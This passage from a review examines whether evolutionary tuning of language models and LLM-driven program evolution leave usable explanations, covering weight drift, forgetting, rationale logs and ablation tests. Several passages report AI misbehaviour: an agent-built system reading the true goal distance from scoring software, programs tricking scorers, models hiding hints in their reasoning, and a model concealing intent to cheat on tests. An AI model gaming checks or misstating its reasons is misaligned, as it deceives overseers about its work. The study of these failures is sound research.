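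Models with similar accuracy can still behave differently. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave models up to 32 attempts at each question. A Llama model with three billion weights averaged 47.1% on the first attempt after GRPO and 45.9% after the evolution strategy. But within 32 attempts, it answered 77.0% of the questions correctly at least once after GRPO and 80.4% after the evolution strategy, compared with 78.6% before any tuning. A researcher can find this difference by testing the models, but not by measuring how far their weights moved.

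### A random walk of the predicted length

Hoy and colleagues explain the enormous change in the weights with a short calculation. Take a weight that has no effect on the rewards. At each step, it moves by α/N times a sum of 30 random numbers, each multiplied by a copy's Z. The squares of the Z values always add up to N, so the variance of this move is (α²/N²) × N, or α²/N. The moves at different steps are independent, so their variances add up to α²T/N after T steps. Over d such weights, the expected squared length of the change is

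‖Δθ‖² = α²dT/N

The settings were α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and the model has d = 4.02 billion weights. After 100 steps, the formula gives

0.00075² × 4,020,000,000 × 100 / 30 ≈ 7,540

The square root is about 86.8. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 after the Countdown training, and the formula works equally well for the tasks that followed.

| After training on | Steps so far | Length from formula | Measured length | GRPO's length |
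|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula describes a model that learns nothing, but it predicts the length of the change in a model that learned to solve most Countdown puzzles.

Part of this agreement is automatic. Because the program standardizes the rewards, each step is about 8.7 long whatever the copies score. With the rewards shuffled among the copies at every step, the model would move about as far and learn nothing. The stronger evidence is that the steps add up as they would in a random walk. A hundred steps moved the model only 87, compared with about 870 if they had all been in the same direction, and four times as many steps moved it only twice as far.

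Only a tiny part of the movement is useful. In Hoy and colleagues' simplest model of the search, the average progress per step in the most helpful direction is at most α. Even if all 100 steps had made that much progress in the same direction, the total would be 0.075, less than a thousandth of the distance the language model moved. Dailey and colleagues estimate that a model with seven billion weights moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every useful unit.

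Almost all of the change in the weights is therefore drift, so comparing the weights before and after tuning reveals little about what the model learned. An investigator comparing two genomes in the Avida lineage might have had ten mutations to revert one at a time. The fine-tuned model has about four billion changes, and reverting a typical one would have no measurable effect.

The pattern has exceptions. In separate 500-step runs, Hoy and colleagues tracked each part of two models. The large tables of weights followed the formula closely, but the normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, often did not. Many of these layers changed quickly at first and then stopped, as if the task constrained them. They contain a tiny share of the weights, but an investigator looking for changes that matter could reasonably start there.

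Ba and colleagues also found many of the largest changes in normalization layers. They could undo most of the smaller changes throughout a tuned model with little loss of accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found that the largest 10% of the changes in one of their models produced about three quarters of its improvement. They suggest a specialized subnetwork may be responsible.

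Chance can explain part of this result. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest 10% contain about 44% of the total squared length and about 44% of any slight useful push mixed in with the noise. Those weights could therefore preserve much of the improvement even if they don't form a real subnetwork. Repeating the tuning with new seeds would be a better test, because weights in a real subnetwork should change a lot in every run, while with drift the weights that change most should differ each time.

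### Whether the tuned model forgets

Changes that don't affect the reward can still damage abilities that the training questions don't test. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

Qiu and colleagues tuned a model to give short answers and measured its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much the probabilities of its possible responses have changed. They treat a low value as a sign that a model has kept its earlier abilities. The evolution strategy gave average values of 0.27 and 0.81 with two settings, while the GRPO runs ranged from 0.86 to 1.59. Some of the GRPO models also learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, but none of the evolved models did.

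Abdi and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion. They trained a smaller model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. With the evolution strategy, the model was close to its best at Countdown after about 200 steps. Its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its peak, while the GRPO model's accuracy remained stable. They blamed the decline on the size and spread of the weight changes, but HellaSwag was their only test of earlier abilities.

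Hoy and colleagues' findings can explain both results. After training on Countdown alone, their evolved model had a lower KL divergence on Countdown questions than the GRPO model (0.21 against 0.38), consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding. But evolutionary training on one task changed the model's answers on other tasks more than GRPO did. The change on other tasks averaged 53% of the change on the trained task, compared with 23% for GRPO, though the figure varied greatly between runs.

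With 100 steps per task, the evolved model mostly kept what it had learned on earlier tasks, but with 300 it clearly got worse at them. Even with 100 steps, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model's rose slightly. On a test of following instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

Hoy and colleagues suggest that a random walk does little harm to a model's general abilities until it has gone far enough. As evidence, they moved the original model in random directions and in the direction of the evolved solution, and found similar losses on the general tests. The theory also fits the continued decline that Abdi and colleagues saw. When a model has little left to learn, its copies earn nearly equal rewards, but standardizing the rewards magnifies even tiny differences, so the model keeps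 taking full-sized steps.

Ba and colleagues instead think Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted, adapting too closely to its 200 training questions. Their own evolved models moved 41 to 44 times as far as the GRPO ones, yet generally kept their performance on other tasks. The test with random directions favors drift as the cause, since a random direction can't overfit. But Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 questions per task, so separating the two explanations would require runs that vary the number of questions and the number of steps independently.

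If drift caused the loss of HellaSwag accuracy, selection does not explain it. HellaSwag questions never affected a reward, so the search neither favored the loss nor prevented it.

### What gradients add

Gradient descent doesn't record reasons either. A gradient is only a list of numbers, and a GRPO log contains no explanation of why the model now multiplies before it adds. GRPO also gives the same credit to every part of an answer, as Ba and colleagues explain, so a clever step and a pointless one count equally in the same correct solution. The finished networks are just as hard to read, and the misleading selective neurons in image classifiers were found in networks trained by gradient descent. Biderman and colleagues' call to study how networks develop would make little sense if gradient training already left a record of reasons.

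Gradient descent produces more specific evidence than an evolution strategy, although it doesn't record reasons either. A reward in an evolution strategy applies to a whole copy of the model and a whole batch of questions, while a gradient assigns credit to individual weights and can do so for a single training example.

Researchers use these gradients to trace a model's behavior to its training data. Suppose a model trained on example z, and an investigator wants to know how this affected its behavior on a new case z′. A simple estimate, which Google researchers published in 2020 under the name TracIn, is

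influence of z on z′ ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(θₜ, z) · ∇L(θₜ, z′)

Here L is the error and ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding up the results. The sum covers the steps at which the model trained on z. A term is large and positive if a step that reduced the error on z should also have reduced it on z′. The estimate is rough and takes a lot of computation for large models, but it uses quantities that describe what each training step did.

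If the bank had trained its system by gradient descent, an auditor could use this method to rank the 1,000 past loans by how strongly they pushed the system toward rejecting a particular applicant. The loans at the top of the list might all belong to Riverside borrowers who defaulted. But those borrowers had all missed payments too, so the auditor could not tell from the list which of the two properties the system had learned to use. Tracing a decision to training data helps explain where it came from, but to find the reason for the decision, the auditor would still have to test the system on altered applications.

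An evolution strategy could support a similar analysis if it kept more of what it already computes. To calculate a copy's reward, the program checks every answer, then averages the results. Suppose it also saved the result rᵢⱼ of copy i on each question j. With M questions, the share of a step that belongs to question j is

Δθⱼ = (α / NMs) Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − r̄ⱼ) εᵢ

where r̄ⱼ is the copies' average result on question j and s is the standard deviation of their total rewards. The shares of all the questions add up exactly to the step that the model took. For 3,000 copies and 200 questions, the extra log would contain 600,000 right-or-wrong results, or 75 kilobytes.

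The investigator could then rebuild the model at each step from the seeds and compute the gradient of the behavior being investigated. The training run never calculated this gradient, but it can be calculated afterwards for an ordinary language model. Multiplying it by each question's share of the step would estimate how much that question had strengthened or weakened the behavior. This would be harder with Sarkar and colleagues' small language model, which computes entirely in whole numbers.

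With only 30 copies per step, these estimates would depend heavily on chance. A chemistry question could be credited with improving arithmetic because the copies that answered it correctly happened to have noise that helped with arithmetic. The estimate would still be informative about this particular run, but someone who wanted to know whether chemistry questions generally improve arithmetic would have to repeat the run with new seeds. Researchers could use the extra log to credit questions, but not to separate the few useful weight changes from the drift.

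### Looking at activity instead of weights

No published study appears to have traced features or circuits in a language model tuned by an evolution strategy. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognizable, and circuits are the connected parts that compute with them. The weight comparisons by Hoy, Ba and Park and their colleagues show where the weights changed and which changes could be removed, but they largely don't show how those changes affect the model's behavior.

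Existing tools are suitable for studying what such tuning changes in a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study models trained by reinforcement learning. These autoencoders break a network's activity down into features that people can try to name. Another approach is to compare a model's activity before and after tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference on the first few words of random text often reveals what the tuning was for. Adding this difference back to the model's activity can make it write text like its training examples.

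Such a comparison would ignore drift that doesn't affect the network's activity. Some drift does affect it, though, since the evolved models' answers changed on tasks they had not trained on. To control for this, a researcher could tune a second model with the rewards shuffled among its copies. That model would drift about as far without learning the task, so a difference that appeared only in the model tuned with unshuffled rewards would be a good place to look for what it had learned.

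Evolution strategies can also train models to describe one aspect of themselves. Park and colleagues used one to improve models' reports of what they know. Each perturbed copy of a model answered a factual question and, in a separate conversation, was asked whether it knew the answer. It earned one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate report. An evolution strategy needs only the total score, so the two answers can come from separate conversations. Before tuning, one model with three billion weights was wrong on 54% of the questions it said it could answer. After tuning, it was wrong on 30%.

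The score alone can't show how the model makes these reports. The model might check whether it can recall the answer, or it might say yes whenever a question sounds familiar, and both methods would earn points on ordinary trivia. Park and colleagues tried to tell these methods apart by teaching a smaller model facts about invented events, which it couldn't have met in its original training. They then tuned it with real trivia and asked it about the invented events. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate ability, its reports improved from 0.20 to 0.65.

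This makes familiarity from the original training an unlikely explanation, but the model had practiced on half of the questions about the invented events. Its reports on those questions might reflect that practice rather than its ability to answer them. Even an accurate report would show only that the model can answer a question, not why it gives a particular answer.

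## Programs improved by a language model that explains its changes

Evolutionary search can produce a ten-line program with named variables and comments, which people can read, unlike a list of four billion tuned weights. Such programs are the best counterexample to the idea that evolved systems come without reasons. The case has become stronger since 2023, because in many newer systems a language model proposes the changes and can write down why it proposes each.

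### Readable formulas and inert code

Genetic programming, which John Koza made popular in the early 1990s, evolves formulas and programs. Each candidate is a tree whose branches are smaller formulas. The search makes new candidates by swapping branches between two trees or replacing a branch with a random one.

Suppose a gardener wants a formula for the liters of water a tomato bed needs each day. The formula can use the temperature *t* in degrees Celsius and the hours of sunshine *s*. The test data come from three summer days.

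| Temperature *t* | Sunshine *s* | Water needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 28 | 14 | 14 |

The search returns

water = t/2 + (s − s) × (t + 7)

Everything after the first plus sign is inert code, which runs but has no effect, because s − s is always zero. Anyone who notices this can shorten the formula to t/2 and see that the program works by halving the temperature.

The formula doesn't show why the search settled on temperature. Watering by *s* alone would also have scored perfectly, since the hot days in the tests were the sunny ones. If the plants' need for water depends on sunshine, the formula will fail on a cold, bright day, and the gardener could not have learned this by reading the formula.

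The inert code may have spread only because it was attached to useful code, but selection may also have favored it indirectly. The tree for this formula has 11 points at which the search can replace a branch. Replacements at the three points in t + 7 can't affect the result, because the program multiplies t + 7 by zero. The tree for t/2 has only three points, and a replacement at any of them will usually spoil the formula. The longer formula is therefore more likely to have offspring as good as itself, even though the extra code never raised its own score. Thompson suggested a similar explanation for the small size of the tone circuit. His strings had a fixed length, so a circuit that used fewer cells had more bits that could change without harm, whereas a formula can gain harmless parts by growing.

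Researchers call this growth without improvement "bloat." Zhou and colleagues' 2024 roadmap for evolutionary computation and explainable AI lists remedies such as scores that favor compact rule sets and operators that edit rules. These make the result easier to read but don't explain why the remaining parts are there.

### Language models as the source of changes

Random edits to ordinary program code usually break it. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, gets its edits from a language model instead. It shows the model some high-scoring programs, asks for a better one, then runs, scores and stores the result. FunSearch found a larger cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any known before. It also found new rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as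 possible.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends the idea to whole codebases. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user describes the goal and supplies a starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve can't modify. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the model's changes draw on the logic of the parent programs and on the user's expert advice. In most of that work, the evolved programs were themselves search procedures. Each had a fixed time to look for a mathematical object, and its score was the quality of the best one it found. A mathematician can check such an object without understanding the program that found it.

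*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a related system that filters out repetitive programs. If a new program's code closely resembles one in the archive, a language model judges whether it is meaningfully different. The system can therefore reject a program without scoring it, and only a log that includes the model's judgment would show why.

These systems keep a database of programs, their parents and their scores. The language model can also attach a sentence explaining what each change is for, as programmers do when they save their work. This sentence is the proposal reason, and nothing like it accompanied the circuits, digital organisms or neural networks in the earlier cases. The model can write it before the program is scored, and it may guide the code the model writes. But the score comes from running the code, so identical programs get the same score whether the reasons attached to them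 are good or foolish.

The FunSearch paper presented the readability of its programs as an advantage. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) disputes this after examining evolved packing rules. Its experiments found that one rule's behavior has a threshold at 21, a number that doesn't appear in the code. Finding it took the same kind of experiment that an unreadable rule would have required.

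A more careful way to use readable programs is to treat them as hypotheses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) does this with programs that AlphaEvolve wrote to model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. It does not claim that the programs show how the players really decide, and it analyzes the simplest program that fits well rather than the best-fitting one.

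### Proposed for one reason, kept for another

Suppose a company evolves a delivery-planning program that tries as many routes as it can in ten seconds and returns the shortest. A language model proposes rounding every distance to the nearest kilometer so that small errors in the map don't mislead the search. The average route length falls from 120 to 112 kilometers, and the change survives.

An engineer notices that the new version gets through two million routes in ten seconds and the old one only a million, because the new version uses whole-number arithmetic, which is faster. To find out what helped, the engineer stops the new version after a million routes and gives the old one enough time for two million.

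| | One million routes | Two million routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact distances** | 120 km (parent) | 112 km (extra test) |
| **Rounded distances** | 120 km (extra test) | 112 km (child) |

The model proposed the rounding because of the map errors, but those errors made no difference, and the search selected the change for speed. As with the harmful step before EQU in Avida, the log lacked the combinations needed to identify this reason. If the company believed the model's explanation and later bought more accurate maps, it might remove the rounding as unnecessary, and its routes would get longer.

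Real evolved code contains many reasons of this untested kind. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects the logs of 121 runs from four such systems, with 10,672 programs. One edit changes a program that places points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. The old version restarted its search 35 times, with a comment that more restarts help it escape poor solutions. The new version restarts 25 times, with a comment that this balances restarts against run length. Each run now has more steps, "for deeper exploration" according to another comment, but the total number of steps fell by a fifth, from 8.75 million to 7 million.

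The same edit also changed the rule for accepting bad moves and deleted the program's final phase. The score rose by 0.067. The comments were plausible before and after the edit, but we can't tell from a single score which of the changes helped.

Descriptions that a model writes afterwards can be wrong too. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into nine types. Its labels exactly matched a human's on 74.5% of 200 sampled edits. One edit labeled "refactor", which means a rearrangement that leaves the program's behavior unchanged, raised the score by 9,248 points. The edit only moved a definition to an earlier line. The old version probably didn't compile, since C++ requires such a definition to come before the code that uses it. If so, the points came from existing code that couldn't run before the edit.

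Some systems feed explanations back into the search. In *GigaEvo* (2025), a language model looks at each code change and the resulting change in score, then writes an explanation of how they are connected for use in later prompts. One explanation attributes a gain of 0.19 to a clearer output format. The model writes this after seeing the score, so it is interpreting the result, not recording why the change was proposed. *EvoMem* (2026) turns successful changes into memory cards that later runs can consult, even on other problems. The cards made some of those runs faster or better, so some of their advice must be useful. But if a card credits a change that didn't help and was only made alongside one that did, later runs may copy the unhelpful change, and its frequent appearance will then look like evidence that it works.

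*Rehearse* (2026) presents a benchmark of real code changes in which a separate model wrote a rationale for each change without seeing whether it had worked. Hiding the result keeps hindsight out of the rationale, so the measured result can contradict it. The rationale still isn't the proposer's reason for the change, because a different model wrote it after the change was made.

### MadEvolve's reports

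*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026), a cosmology paper, describes a system that evolves programs to improve scientific algorithms and then automatically writes a report on what it found. The researchers ran it four times across three tasks.

| Task | Starting score | Final score | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the early distribution of matter, starting from the standard method | 0.752 | 0.924 | 1,165 |
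| The same, starting from the best human method they knew of | 0.933 | 0.959 | 386 |
| Recover large-scale structure hidden by foregrounds in radio maps | 0.743 | 0.971 | 342 |
| Predict a signal from hot gas, using simulations of gravity alone | 0.613 (error) | 0.230 (error) | 233 |

The first three scores are correlations with the right answer, so higher is better. MadEvolve also tunes each candidate's numerical settings before scoring it. Otherwise the search might reject a good idea because the model had supplied a poor number.

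To write its report, the system first traces the best program's lineage back to the start, listing the score, the code change and the model that proposed it at each step. It then gives a language model the complete code of the original and final programs, their scores and some background physics. The language model identifies the main differences and suggests a physical rationale for each. Finally, the system combines this material into a narrative with tables and annotated code.

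Li and colleagues say that the reports greatly sped up their understanding and reduced the time they needed to tell scientifically meaningful innovations from possible artifacts of overfitting. This is their experience, not a measurement, but it is believable, since a guide to unfamiliar code saves time even when parts of it are wrong. None of the stages includes an experiment on any part of the program, so the second-stage model's explanation of why a difference might help is a guess.

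One of the language model's guesses was wrong. The program for reconstructing early matter smooths the data by different amounts in different directions. According to the report, this corrects for distortions that the motion of galaxies causes in maps of the sky, but the simulations used true positions and had no such distortions. Li and colleagues suspect that the model borrowed the idea from the literature. The tuned amounts of smoothing were nearly equal in all directions, and when the physicists removed the feature by hand, performance on the test simulations didn't change significantly.

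The feature may therefore have survived only because it came along with other changes that raised the score. It may also have suited the one simulation used for scoring, which the physicists note may have been slightly lopsided by chance. Either possibility undermines their remark that a technique must improve the score to enter the report. The final program must score well overall, but it can include parts that don't help.

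The researchers checked other explanations less thoroughly. The radio-map program contains another correction for the same missing distortions, with a tuned value of 1.055, where 1 would mean no correction. The researchers read the hot-gas program's code and confirmed that it multiplies a density by a temperature, which matches the physical definition of the signal. They did not investigate in detail whether its model of the temperature makes physical sense. Reading the code confirmed what the program computes, but not that this is why it predicts well.

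Tests on new data gave better evidence about overfitting than the narratives did. All four evolved programs beat their starting points on simulations the search had never used. On a finer grid, the program that started from the standard method kept its lead. The one that started from the best human method fell behind that method at small scales, so part of its advantage seems to depend on the grid it evolved on.

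The lineage was also useful. By generation 52, the radio-map program had nine settings and scored 0.971. Later versions had up to 64 settings but reached only 0.973. A physicist who wants to understand the method should study the generation 52 program.

### Testing changes one at a time

Explanations based on experiments are still uncommon in this field. In *From Performance to Understanding*, van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) complain that algorithm design with language models rarely reveals why an algorithm works or which components matter. They call for benchmarks that measure how much each component contributes to performance.

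Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in robotics. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, they had coding agents redesign published systems that navigate buildings, answer questions about a scene or move objects. One of these systems, MapGPT, follows written directions through a simulated building. After the search, the researchers added each surviving edit by itself to the original MapGPT and ran each modified version three times on tasks the search had not used. The original succeeded on 39.4% of these tasks. The table shows the change in percentage points for edits from two of the search methods, KDLoop and AFlow.

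| Search method | Edit | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| KDLoop | describe actions differently and tolerate errors in height | +5.7 |
| KDLoop | new check before stopping | +0.3 |
| KDLoop | complete redesign | +5.6 |
| AFlow | ignore small differences in height | +5.2 |
| AFlow | new decision rules | −0.2 |
| AFlow | tags in the record of past moves | −3.6 |
| AFlow | complete redesign | +6.6 |

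In both redesigns, a single edit can account for most of the gain, and the two searches found nearly the same improvement independently. The coding agents did not single out these edits, although they had detailed logs of every attempt. KDLoop even keeps a list of its hypotheses and marks them as confirmed or refuted.

AFlow's three edits gained a total of only 1.4 points when each was added to the original alone, but 6.6 when all three were added together. The tags may help only in combination with the other edits, or the difference may be partly chance, since success rates typically varied by a point or two between runs. Removing the tags from the complete redesign would test more directly whether it needs them.

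The tests on new tasks also exposed a bad redesign of another navigation system, which had gained 4 points on the search tasks but lost 9 on new ones. Most of the loss came from an edit that made the system take a vote among three answers. Another redesign of that system scored well during the search, but its component for tracking progress read the true distance to the goal from the scoring software. This raised the score, so the problem could be recognized only by looking at individual attempts, and the researchers left that design out of the tests on new tasks. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls such gains "meaningless progress" and gives the example of a program that returns an unexpected type of data to trick the scoring function.

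Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the progress in their logs came from new ideas. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only the numerical settings, with 24 trials for each program. This improved 22 of them. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the end of the same run, and 13 were at least as good. An account of the new ideas in the second half of such a run could therefore describe changes that the program didn't need.

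They also went back to 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, and gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The model almost never reproduced the original program, but its new programs typically achieved 76% of the original score. Evidently, many details of the winning program were one choice among several that would have worked, so the best explanation for a particular line may be that the model happened to write it.

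*Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) reports the effects of disabling parts of the search system, such as the division of the population into separate groups. These results can help an engineer design the next search, but they don't explain any line of the resulting program. Each version ran only once because of the cost, so luck may account for some of the differences.

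### Whether the stated reason guided the proposal

The model may also have made a change for a different reason than the one it gives. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how well models report what influenced their answers by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

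Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of why it acted. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they also penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating. They recommend against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

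Neither experiment involved evolved programs. In the systems described here, selection depends only on the code, so it creates no direct pressure to hide anything in the explanation. That could change if a company trained the model that proposes changes to avoid suspicious explanations, for example by rejecting every change whose stated purpose was to exploit a flaw in the scoring function. The model might then learn to state a different purpose for the same change.

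Researchers can look for influences on a proposal without relying on the model's explanation. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses a method that works backwards from the code a model has written through the network's layers, dividing credit for the code among the words of the prompt. This could show that a line of code came mainly from an example program rather than the user's advice, but not what the line was meant to achieve.

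Language models also tend to return to earlier code when they change programs. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models make chains of successive changes to programs without selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Random branch replacement, the traditional method in genetic programming, showed no comparable tendency. In the logs from Pelleriti and colleagues, about 30% of the lines that a model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) reports that many changes do nothing.

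The Technion researchers drew a clue from structures that appear in many separate runs. That clue is weaker when a language model proposes the changes, because the model may simply tend to write those structures. A run without selection can serve as a control. If a structure is just as common there, its frequency is no evidence that selection favored it.

### Patterns across the whole population

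Investigators can also ignore ancestry and look for patterns among all the candidates a search has scored. For example, they can look for partial solutions, which are small sets of choices that good candidates share. The simplest way is to compare the average score of candidates that have a feature with the average of those that don't.

The average scores of the twelve greenhouse vent controllers are misleading. Candidates with a 1 at position 8 averaged 4.4 and the others 3.1, although no test covered position 8. Candidates with a 1 at position 7 averaged 3.5 and the others 3.75, although a 1 there is correct. This happened because the candidates are related. Every 1 at position 8 comes from candidate 1b, which was good for other reasons, while the 1s at position 7 first appeared in two weaker candidates.

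A surrogate model does better. This is a simple formula that an investigator fits to the scores so that it predicts them from the features. If each position adds or subtracts a fixed amount, only one formula fits all twelve vent scores:

score = 3 − x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₅ − x₆ + x₇

Here x₁ is the bit at position 1, and so on. The formula correctly gives position 7 one point and positions 4 and 8 none. So the log did contain enough information to credit position 7 for the last improvement, provided the investigator assumed that the positions act separately.

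That conclusion depends on candidate 1d, the only candidate with different bits at positions 4 and 7. Without it, the formula could not separate the effects of those positions. Candidate 1d also had the lowest score, so pruning the log would have deleted it. The conclusion depends just as much on the assumption, because a formula of this kind can't represent two parts that each serve as a backup for the other, or a mutation like the one in Avida that was harmful until the next one occurred.

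Sensitivity analysis changes one variable of a finished solution at a time and measures the effect on the score. A variant finds how far a variable can move in each direction without changing the score. An engineer can use this to see which dimensions of a part need precise manufacturing. The results describe only the solution as it is now, so they have the same limits as single knockouts.

Engineers can also look for design rules that many good solutions share. In 2006, Kalyanmoy Deb and Aravind Srinivasan named this "innovization". The method suits searches with several goals, such as low weight and high strength, which produce a range of good compromises. If some relation between two dimensions holds in all of them, it may be a principle that engineers can use without repeating the search. But the relation may also come from a shared ancestor or, when a language model proposes the designs,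 from a bias in the model's proposals. An engineer can check by scoring designs that break the rule.

### What practitioners ask for

Zhou and colleagues define an explanation as a tool that helps people understand certain aspects of a model or algorithm, and they accept that it need not capture everything. Their roadmap gives several reasons for wanting one. People who use an optimizer for scheduling or logistics remain accountable when its plan goes wrong. An explanation can reveal that a solution exploits a mistake in the problem's definition, or bring out preferences that nobody thought to include in the score. It may also provide the audit trail that a regulator requires.

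Stegherr, Heider and colleagues (2026) asked for more specific requirements in *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization*. Five experts described five problems: modeling the friction of a robot arm, placing patches of carbon-fiber-like composite, optimizing the shape of a part, and two kinds of medical imaging. All five wanted explanations because they would not trust the results otherwise and would prefer conventional methods that may be less efficient.

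| What needs explaining | Problems that require it |
|---|---|
| The result, including the influence of each variable and stability over several runs | robot arm, composite patches, both kinds of imaging |
| How the search reached the result | composite patches, part shape, one kind of imaging |
| Why the algorithm has its particular settings | composite patches, part shape, one kind of imaging |
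| How much of the range of possible solutions the search covered | robot arm, one kind of imaging |

A search log can help explain how the search reached its result and how much of the search space it covered. The people who set up the algorithm can explain its settings. Further experiments are needed to determine how each variable influences the result and how stable the result is, and a fluent report from a language model cannot replace them.

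The robot-arm expert cared mainly about the solution and much less about how the search had found it, but wanted to know how widely it had explored the possibilities in order to trust that the solution was a good one. Stegherr and colleagues found existing methods for most of these needs, such as diagrams that show the paths of several runs and where they overlap, but hardly any examples of their use on problems like these five. They say that researchers still have to work out which explanations help someone who is an expert on the problem but not on the algorithm.
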